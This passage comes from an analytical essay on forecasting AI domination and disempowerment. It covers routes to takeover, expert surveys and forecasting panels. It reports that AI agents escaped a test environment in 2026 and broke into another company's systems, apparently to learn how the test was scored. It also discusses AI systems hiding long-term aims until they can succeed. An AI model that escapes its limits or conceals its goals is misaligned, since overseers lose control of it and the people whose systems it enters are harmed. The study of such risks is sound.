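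This reply is good for the economy, since shareholders don't need to work to give orders. It is weaker for the state, because a vote counts only if somebody enforces the result. Kulveit and colleagues would add that owners who tell their systems to go slowly lose out to competitors, and that people can't supervise work done at the speed and scale of AI.

Oil states offer a partial test. Norway found oil in 1969 and is still a democracy, which suggests that institutions built before the money arrives can survive it. The test is only partial because Norway still depends on its workers and taxpayers.

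A forecaster can write a separate chain for this route. With invented numbers, there might be a 60% chance that AI does most paid work by 2070, a 30% chance that ordinary people then lose most of their political influence, and a 20% chance that they never get it back:

0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 3.6%.

The last figure is the most debatable. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss would be effectively irreversible, while anyone who thinks a slow process leaves time to change course would choose a much lower number. In his review, Lifland put the chance of catastrophe through Carlsmith's chain at 30% and the chance of catastrophe caused by AI in any way at 35 to 40%, which gives a rough idea of how much the missing routes matter to one forecaster.

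### Rule by a few people

Carlsmith says his total excludes cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people. Past dictators needed many people to obey them. The leaders of the August 1991 coup in Moscow included the heads of the army and the security service, but the forces they expected to storm the Russian parliament did not, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI soldiers and officials that followed every order would remove the need for human obedience.

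This route also requires several steps. AI has to be good enough to replace the soldiers, police and officials whose refusal could stop a coup. A small group has to gain control of it before rivals have anything similar, then overcome opposition from the courts, the legislature and other countries. Finally, the group's rule has to last. Most dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, the elite split or a foreign army won. AI could help a ruler watch the elite, but it would probably help less against a foreign army if other states have strong AI too. The last step may be the least likely, because rule has to be permanent to count as domination.

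An AI system that reliably does what its operator wants is less likely to seize power for itself but more useful to an operator who wants to seize power, so progress on safety could make this route more likely. Suppose a breakthrough halves the probability of Carlsmith's third step from 40% to 20%, which lowers his total through the fifth step from 5.4% to 2.7%. If the breakthrough also raises the chance of permanent rule by a few from 2% to 4% (again, invented figures), the sum of the two falls only from 7.4% to 6.7%. Better-behaved AI would reduce the chance of domination much more if it also refused to help anyone carry out a coup.

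Routes can overlap, so adding their probabilities can count the same future twice. For example, a few people might use AI to seize power and then lose control of the AI. With 5.4% for Carlsmith's route, 3.6% for gradual disempowerment and 2% for rule by a few, the total is 11% if no two happen together and 5.4% if the smaller routes happen only alongside the largest.

### The 2026 incidents

Until recently, forecasters had to rely almost entirely on argument for these steps. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and entered the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents also reached real systems without permission in other incidents that year. OpenAI published detailed reports with two outside investigators, METR and the safety group Redwood Research, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

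Some forecasters see these incidents as early signs of losing control. Nobody told the agents to break into another company, and many of them worked together to do it. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Although that aim is modest, their behavior fits Carlsmith's mechanism on a small scale, since they gained access because it helped with a task.

Others see the incidents as faults that companies found and contained. The agents were in a test, the damage was far below $1 trillion, and the reports let other developers fix similar weaknesses. But "found and contained" is a little generous, because by OpenAI's account, it did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

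In September, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who later joined its board, backed an Anthropic researcher's warning about human extinction. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) links the new concern to a year of rapid gains in AI's autonomy, hacking ability and usefulness for AI research.

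In a 2025 essay written before these incidents, the sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment speculative. They argued that people could handle badly behaved AI much as they handle other unreliable software, by restricting its permissions and monitoring what it does. On that view, people should respond to an agent breaking out of a badly secured test by securing the tests better.

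Christiano's statement is hard to use as a forecast because it has no number or date. Estimates of *p(doom)*, the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, often have a number but no date or route. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine these odds. The odds can't be measured, but a forecaster can still work out how much a piece of evidence should change her estimate.

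How far the incidents should raise her estimate depends on how much more likely they were if people are going to lose control than if they are not. Say she started at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19, and thinks incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening by now in a world heading for loss of control and a 50% chance in a world that will cope. The evidence multiplies her odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, giving 1.8 to 19, or about 8.7%. Someone who thought careless testing would lead to break-ins in either world should hardly change their estimate. Both sides would be easier to believe if they had written down these two percentages before July.

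The incidents also make Carlsmith's third step more likely, because developers used systems that they could not keep within limits. They may make the fourth less likely, since his 35% chance of avoiding serious damage rested partly on people seeing smaller accidents and responding. Soares expected people to respond poorly even to such warnings, and thought that only systems within a narrow range of ability could do great harm and still be stopped. Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, and other companies' support for it, are so far evidence against Soares's prediction of a poor response, but similar break-ins after companies say they have fixed the problem would support it.

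A drop in the number of incidents would be harder to interpret. Carlsmith points out that a system with long-term aims might behave well for years, until it had a good chance of succeeding, so fewer incidents could mean either that companies control their systems better or that the systems hide their aims better. Companies could learn more by staging break-ins without warning the staff who watch for them, and could publish how many the staff catch and how long it takes.

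## Surveying experts

Carlsmith's estimate of the chance of domination is one person's judgement, which a dozen reviewers then checked. A survey can collect thousands of such judgements from people who work on AI, and can be repeated with the same questions a few years later. The results of AI surveys can change a great deal depending on who is invited, who replies, how the questions are worded or how the organisers combine the answers.

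### The AI Impacts survey

Katja Grace of AI Impacts leads the longest-running survey of this kind, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. It asks researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences about, among other things, *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports on the latest of the survey's four rounds.

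| Fielded | Answers analysed | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance that machines can do all occupations by | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

The 2016 figure in the last column comes from a slightly different question. That year the researchers estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with extinction as the example, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

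AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six venues in 2023, and 2,052 replied, or about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake. The mean estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similar was 18.3%. Across three versions of that question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. When asked which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

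The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but opinion probably moved less than that suggests. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Many people round their answers to exactly 5% or 10%, so a small change in the answers can move the median from one to the other. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, so the two rounds may have reached somewhat different people.

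### Tasks and jobs

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job, so the dates in the table's two date columns should roughly agree. In the latest round the dates are 56 years apart, and in earlier rounds the gap was larger.

Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions ask researchers to consider only what is feasible, not what people would adopt. Both also exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, say they don't know the cause but describe two differences in how the questions are set up. The question about tasks assumes that science continues without major disruption. The question about jobs follows others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and a request to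 name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Researchers who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date.

Researchers in the 2023 survey also estimated how much of the distance to human-level ability their own field had covered since they joined it. Extending that progress in a straight line gave a third median forecast of 19 years, close to the 24 years for all tasks and far from the 93 years for all jobs.

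The gap between the dates for tasks and jobs makes a large difference to the displacement question proposed earlier, which resolves in 2045. The researchers' latest date for tasks implies that machines will more likely than not be able to do every task by then. For jobs, the 2023 answers gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance only by 2116, which suggests a figure under 25% for 2045. A forecaster who quotes only one of these dates favors one answer, perhaps without realizing it.

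Neither date is a forecast of displacement. Adoption lags behind ability, which delays displacement, but AI has to do only *most* of the work, so displacement could also come decades before machines master the last few tasks. The task date is probably more useful, because the straight-line estimate supports it and people gave it without first being prompted to imagine a hard case. This preference is weak, because imagining surgeons and shop assistants might also make people think more carefully about what work involves.

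### Years or probabilities

AI Impacts asks about dates in two formats and assigns each researcher one of them at random. With *fixed years*, researchers give the probability that something will be possible within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years. With *fixed probabilities*, they give the number of years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. A perfectly consistent person would describe the same beliefs either way.

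In 2023, researchers who were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave 17 years, or 2040. Those who were asked for the probability of HLMI within fixed numbers of years gave answers that implied 34 years, or 2057. The 17-year difference comes entirely from the question format, and it is more than three times the five years by which the combined forecast moved between the last two rounds. Asking about fixed years has produced later dates in other rounds too. One possible reason is that 20 years looks soon on a list that ends at 50, and people hesitate to give a high probability to something that looks soon.

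Since AI Impacts uses the same two formats every time, the change between rounds is more trustworthy than any single date. Even if the mix of formats made every date ten years too late, the trend towards earlier dates would still be real. The surveyed researchers' expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years by the end of 2024.

To combine the answers, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three pairs of years and probabilities and then averages the curves. The dates in the table are where the average curve crosses 50%, which may not be the date a typical researcher would give. In 2016, for example, the median researcher gave 100 years for the automation of all jobs, while the combined curve crossed 50% at about 120 years. Because the choice of method matters, AI Impacts (2024) published a separate report by Tom Adamczewski on how to analyse these forecasts.

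The long-range forecasts can't be checked yet, but some of the short-range ones can. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and language models were doing it by 2023. They expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by the early 2020s, but robots still could not. AI was therefore ahead of the forecasts on language and behind them on physical work. By 2023, the forecast dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey had moved later, even though the date for HLMI had moved earlier.

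### What the extinction question measures

In the survey's best-known question, researchers estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version restricts the cause to people's inability to control advanced AI, and another limits the period to 100 years. Each researcher gets one version at random.

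This wording combines extinction and disempowerment, which are different outcomes. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed everyone, humanity would be extinct without having been dominated. If AI systems ran the world and treated people kindly, humanity would be disempowered but not extinct. It is also unclear whether permanent rule by a few people with AI counts as disempowerment of the *species*, though such rule is domination in the sense used here. The 10% therefore includes some outcomes that aren't domination and may leave out some that are, so it isn't a forecast of domination.

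In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace lists the question's grouping of extinction with other disasters among the survey's main weaknesses. She chose the wording to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. She can't tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, but suspects the share is low, because some researchers commented that they had other disasters in mind. Headlines that report a "10% chance of extinction" therefore overstate what the researchers said. AI Impacts could measure the share by asking some researchers about extinction and the other disasters in two separate questions.

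In 2023, the version of the question about losing control had a median answer of 10%, while the general version, which includes loss of control along with every other cause, had a median of 5%. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the two medians can't both be right. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, described the 2023 results as full of contradictions. A reader commented on the post that some answers that look inconsistent would make sense if some researchers thought severe disempowerment could be good. This would explain a difference between answers about "disempowerment" and "extremely bad outcome", but not the gap between the two versions that differ only in the cause.

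### Who replies

A survey with a 10% response rate has *non-response bias* if the other 90% would have answered differently. A commenter under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had not opened the 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also raised the possibility of a bias towards alarm.

Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention risk and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. AI Impacts offered $50 and sent several reminders to attract people with no special interest in the subject. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit in annoyance at the word "extinction". She also checked the researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was 5%,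 the same as everyone else's, so the result can't have come from people who were already very worried.

These are good answers to the charge that worried people flooded the survey. They are weaker against the possibility that people who think such forecasts are pointless stayed away, since those people would be missing from every subgroup, and a vague invitation to predict the future of AI would put them off too. In the latest round, 51% of those who replied gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar. Suppose that the 90% who didn't reply were half as likely to give such an answer. The share among everyone invited would then be

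0.10 × 51% + 0.90 × 25.5% ≈ 28%.

If the researchers who didn't reply differed enough from those who did, "half of AI researchers" would become "just over a quarter". Nobody knows whether the difference is that large, and some of the known bias goes the other way. In 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than average, and those who did reply expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner and gave higher risks. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether their answers differ, to estimate the bias directly.

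Another objection concerns *anchoring*, the tendency to drift towards a number one has just seen. Karger and colleagues (2023) gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These people gave probabilities of extinction almost a million times lower than people who were asked the ordinary question. Critics take this to mean that a researcher who writes 5% may mean something tiny. Grace replies that someone who meant 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, and that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. She has a point about rounding, but the experiment still shows that the format of a question can change the answer enormously. It doesn't show which format is more accurate, since the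 lightning example is also an anchor. AI Impacts already assigns wordings at random, so it could try the "1 in X" format on some of the researchers it surveys.

The people building the most advanced systems are probably under-represented as well, because AI companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws its list from. Company staff see models before anyone else, which may lead them to expect faster progress, but they also have money and reputations at stake. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, has released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about one half and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. Palisade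 found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative, with too many from safety teams. The interviews therefore can't be used to estimate how many insiders are this worried.

The choice of whom to survey can change the results more than the wording of the questions. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median chance of 25%, and a mean of 34%, that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Half of them thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2033. They work on these dangers, so they have probably thought about them longer than most conference authors, but many chose the work because they already thought the danger was large. The survey's later date may also explain some of the difference between the two groups' answers.

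Surveys also go out of date quickly. Researchers answered the latest AI Impacts questions before the break-in at Hugging Face and METR's report on Anthropic, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how much more alarmed many specialists became in the autumn of 2026. Christiano, for example, now sees a reasonable chance of a disaster with very many deaths, or the overthrow of the government, within six months. Mother Jones calls that an outlier even within the safety community. The community is small, and some of its members have close personal ties, including Christiano and Cotra, who are married to each other. Its growing alarm could reflect new evidence or friends persuading one another, and a handful of quotations isn't enough to tell which.

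A newer survey, by the website Cybernews in October 2026, questioned only 103 authors of AI papers. Of these, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, according to the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. With so few people, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, before allowing for any bias in who replied. The survey's definition of AGI was also much easier to meet than HLMI. It required a system to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, whereas HLMI requires a system to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. The different definitions could explain most of the gap between "already here" and 2042.

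### Asking about worries

Some researchers object to asking for probabilities at all. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that AI Impacts treats its respondents as if they had special access to the future, and that this hides how uncertain and divided they are. They instead asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories by hand. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse through error or carelessness (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3% named existential risk.

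They conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology. But the 3% is a little misleading, because the team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "power concentration" (3.9%) separately, though both describe routes to domination. Together the three make up about 11%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into two categories. That is more than the share who named jobs, the worry closest to displacement.

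The result doesn't conflict with the AI Impacts figures either. Someone can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe in fifty years and still worry most about present-day harms such as fake videos. Portfolio reports that 83% of researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information such as deepfakes easier to spread, while 46% saw the same in a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

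Grace defends asking for numbers by arguing that people often claim nobody working in AI is worried about extinction, and that even rough guesses can disprove this. Policies also rest on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes them down. This seems right for forecasters, who can't turn a list of worries into a probability. But O'Donovan and colleagues are right that one number hides a lot of disagreement. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of researchers thought a good outcome from HLMI was more likely than a bad one, but almost half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

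O'Donovan and colleagues' sample also has problems. They emailed 99,516 AI preprint authors, offered no payment and wrote only in English. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people whose answers they analysed were about 4% of those invited, compared with 8% for the latest AI Impacts round. They published in March 2026 but ran the survey in June and July 2024, so it is even older than the AI Impacts one.

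### The Delphi method

Unlike an ordinary survey, the *Delphi method*, which RAND developed during the Cold War, lets experts learn from each other without meeting. Each expert first answers anonymously. The organisers then show everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons behind them, and the experts answer again. This usually goes on for two or three rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group, and the written reasons can alert experts to something they had missed.

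A team at MIT ran a three-round Delphi study in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The panel considered 24 kinds of risk and gave 18 of them a chance above 10% of causing a catastrophe by 2030. When the panel assumed that people had adopted cost-effective safeguards, its estimates fell for every risk but stayed above 10% for five. These included "power centralisation" and "inequality and unemployment", the risks closest to domination and displacement respectively. Conditional forecasts like this are useful because they show officials roughly how much safeguards would achieve and where they would fall short.

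The study's definition of a catastrophe, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, was much broader than losing control of the future. Carlsmith compares $1 trillion to six Hurricane Katrinas, or about $170 billion each, so a single hurricane that bad would qualify. Unemployment could cause a catastrophe on this scale even in a country where most people still had jobs.

The numbers are also hard to believe together. If each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

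1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%.

The risks overlap, because one cyberattack could count under several headings, so the implied figure is lower. But an expert who rates 24 risks one at a time never has to look at the total. The organisers could have asked for the total directly and let the panel revise its answers if the total didn't match the individual ratings.

Delphi panels also tend to converge, but that doesn't necessarily make their forecasts accurate. Some people move towards the group because a better argument persuades them, and others because they dislike being the odd one out. When an event will resolve within a year or two, organisers can score each round to find out whether the discussion improved the forecasts, as forecasting panels do, but nobody can do that yet for forecasts of a catastrophe by 2030.

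### Asking language models

Some researchers have started to use language models in place of human respondents. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave the general extinction question from the AI Impacts survey to 241 models from 33 developers on 6 November 2026. He ran each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered. The median answer was 10%, the same as the latest median among the researchers surveyed.

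The models' answers varied much less than the researchers' did. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models and from 0% to 70% for researchers who answered the same question in 2023. In 88% of answers, the models chose loss of control as the most likely of four listed causes. More expensive models gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive.

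Developers train models on much the same text, which includes news stories about the AI Impacts survey, and then adjust the models' behaviour in similar ways. The models' agreement with the experts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from 241 new experts would be. Part of it may repeat the survey's own result, since references to surveys, experts or forecasters appeared in 18% of the models' explanations.

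A standard formula shows how little such copies add. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, then *n* respondents are worth only

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, which is an invented figure, that comes to

241 / (1 + 240 × 0.5) ≈ 2.

Adding another thousand models would still leave the equivalent of about two separate opinions. The same arithmetic applies to people who read the same essays and go to the same conferences, so 59 safety leaders also count as fewer than 59 separate opinions. The researchers' answers vary widely, which suggests that they copy each other less.

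Kauk considers whether the models' answers might reflect information about their own abilities that people don't have. More expensive models gave higher answers, which would fit that idea, but would also be expected if larger models had absorbed more of what people have written on the subject. Newer models' answers were closer together than older models' but no higher. Kauk proposes testing whether the answers stay the same when developers keep published estimates out of the training data. Without such a test, a forecaster who has already used the AI Impacts survey should give the models' 10% almost no extra weight.

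## Running and scoring forecasting panels

People who answer a survey about AI lose nothing by guessing, and they rarely find out whether they were right. A forecasting panel gives them reasons to take more care. The organisers pay for accurate answers, have participants debate in writing, ask the same people the same questions months later, and score the answers once the outcomes are known. AI Impacts also repeats its questions, but it draws a new list of researchers each time, so a shift between rounds can come from a change in who replied. Panel organisers can see whether individuals changed their minds.

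Most panels include both experts and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper for a panel that began in June 2025, gives the usual criteria for a superforecaster. Superforecasters either finished in the top 2% in at least one year of a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, or were highly accurate on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The tournament and the site both dealt mainly with geopolitics.

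### The Brier score

Organisers most often score a yes-or-no forecast with the *Brier score*,

(f − x)²,

where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 90% to something that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it doesn't happen, she scores 0.9² = 0.81. Someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

The score is *proper*, which means that forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they believe. Suppose she thinks an event is 70% likely. If she says 70%, she can expect

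0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21,

and if she claims to be certain, she can expect 0.3 × 1² = 0.30, which is worse. Had the organisers used the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, her honest answer would cost her 0.42 and the exaggerated one only 0.30, so they would be paying her to exaggerate.

Scores are of little use for judging forecasts of rare events. If humanity is still here in 2100, someone who gave extinction a 3% chance will get a Brier score of 0.0009, and someone who gave it 0.38% will get 0.00001, both nearly perfect. To tell these forecasters apart, we would need something like a hundred Earths, on which the first would expect three extinctions and the second none or one. Prizes can't reward a correct forecast of extinction either, because no one would be alive to receive them.

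Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are badly suited to the subject because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. One alternative is *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting what the other participants will forecast. The hope is that someone who can predict where careful people will end up has weighed the same evidence carefully. But if the group shares a mistake, the method rewards its members for making it.

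### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, used both kinds of scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were mostly experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. They made forecasts in four stages, first alone and then in teams, and explained their reasons in writing. The institute gave prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

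The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar published the forecasts on AI. In these forecasts, extinction meant AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, and catastrophe meant AI killing more than 10% of people within five years.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
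| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

On extinction, the experts' figure is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. The two groups also expected the danger to come at different times. If the yearly risk never changed, the experts' 1.1% by 2050 would grow to

1 − 0.989^(78/28) ≈ 3.0%

by 2100, which is just what they gave. The superforecasters' 0.03% would grow to only 0.08%, and they gave 0.38%, so they seem to have expected most of the danger after 2050. These are medians, though, and perhaps no single participant held either pattern of views.

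After the tournament, the institute asked how likely human extinction by 2100 would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Among the people who answered, this assumption raised the superforecasters' estimate from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it, so most of the disagreement was about what AGI would do, and only a small part was about when it would arrive. Superforecasters wrote that killing everyone would be very hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to go to the trouble of reaching them. Worried participants replied that AI might improve itself until it found a way, and would need to succeed only once.

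### Why the argument changed so little

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and let the two groups converge. But they did not, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite a financial incentive to persuade others.

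Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will soon embarrass them. Their evidence is that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else would be. The same pattern could also arise if these participants had spent a lot of time with others who shared their fears. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a leading cause, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

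The superforecasters did better at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years. The institute found that the best reciprocal scorers in both groups gave lower estimates of risk, with a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100 among the best-scoring AI experts. This is not good evidence in the superforecasters' favour, because it rests on only five people and nobody knows whether people who predict their peers well also predict the far future well.

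The format probably didn't help either. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement remembered being in teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for replies. One had forgotten his own reasoning by the time the replies came. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

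### Eight weeks on one disagreement

A fairer test of argument would use fewer people, one subject and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test, held in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

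At the start, the concerned participants gave a median 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.10%. Eight weeks later, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The sceptics had little to do with the five-point drop. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the attention that politicians and the public had paid to AI since GPT-4.

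The team then looked for *cruxes*, questions due to resolve by 2030 whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to shrink a typical gap between a sceptic and a concerned person from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good crux with a sceptic who starts at 1%, thinks a question has a 20% chance of a "yes", and would move to 0.4% after a "no" and only 3.4% after a "yes".

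The two sides started from different reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after people arrived. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with several theoretical steps and said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is at least a partial demonstration, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people the same questions again.

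The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The team asked for the chance that AI would, in that time, cause human extinction, halve the population, or push people's average rating of their own well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The sceptics' low figure for this century therefore reflects an expectation that any disaster will be slow or late, rather than much confidence that AI will turn out well.

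Participants also estimated the year, if any, by which AI would have "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The median was 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics. Few panels have asked a question closer to domination, but this one covers several futures. It might include people letting AI advisers decide for them while being able to dismiss those advisers at any time, or people gradually turning themselves into AI systems, which would be merger. Some participants would not have minded such a future.

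Rosenberg and colleagues chose these 22 people because they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, helped find the concerned group. The two groups' medians show how each camp reasons, but not how many experts belong to it.

### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute tracks opinion over time through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers about once a month, along with superforecasters and members of the public.

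Its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the previous summer about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. A change in who replied therefore can't explain the shift. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which roughly halved the gap between the groups.

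The ninth wave, in May and June, was about harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years:

| Progress in AI up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

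This conditional forecast is useful because it ties the danger to something people will be able to observe within a few years. But a panelist who imagines rapid progress may also imagine fiercer competition between states, or weaker laws, so the forecast isn't clean evidence that speed itself multiplies the danger by five.

The catastrophe question counts only events that kill more than one person in ten, so it misses most of what the four outcomes are about. AI could augment people, merge with them, or do nearly all paid work, and the answer could still be "no catastrophe". The question would also miss a small group using AI to rule everyone permanently, unless the group killed that many people.

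Another question in the same wave is more relevant to rule by a few. China and Russia are the only two of the ten largest economies that the Economist Intelligence Unit's index classes as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will have become authoritarian by 2040. However, authoritarian governments can fall, and the question doesn't require AI to have caused the change.

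Experts also put the chance of a major AI-driven accident or attack by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, at 62%, and superforecasters put it at 70%. Superforecasters are less worried than experts about extinction, but a disaster with 50 deaths is much more like the events they have forecast before.

The wording of one question caused trouble almost at once. Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. The ruling follows the criteria, but many people would say that the kind of restriction the question was about had just happened.

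### Questions that the panel resolves

Combining the panel's 2% and 10% into one overall forecast requires the probability of rapid progress. The panel's first report initially seemed to provide it, stating that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance.

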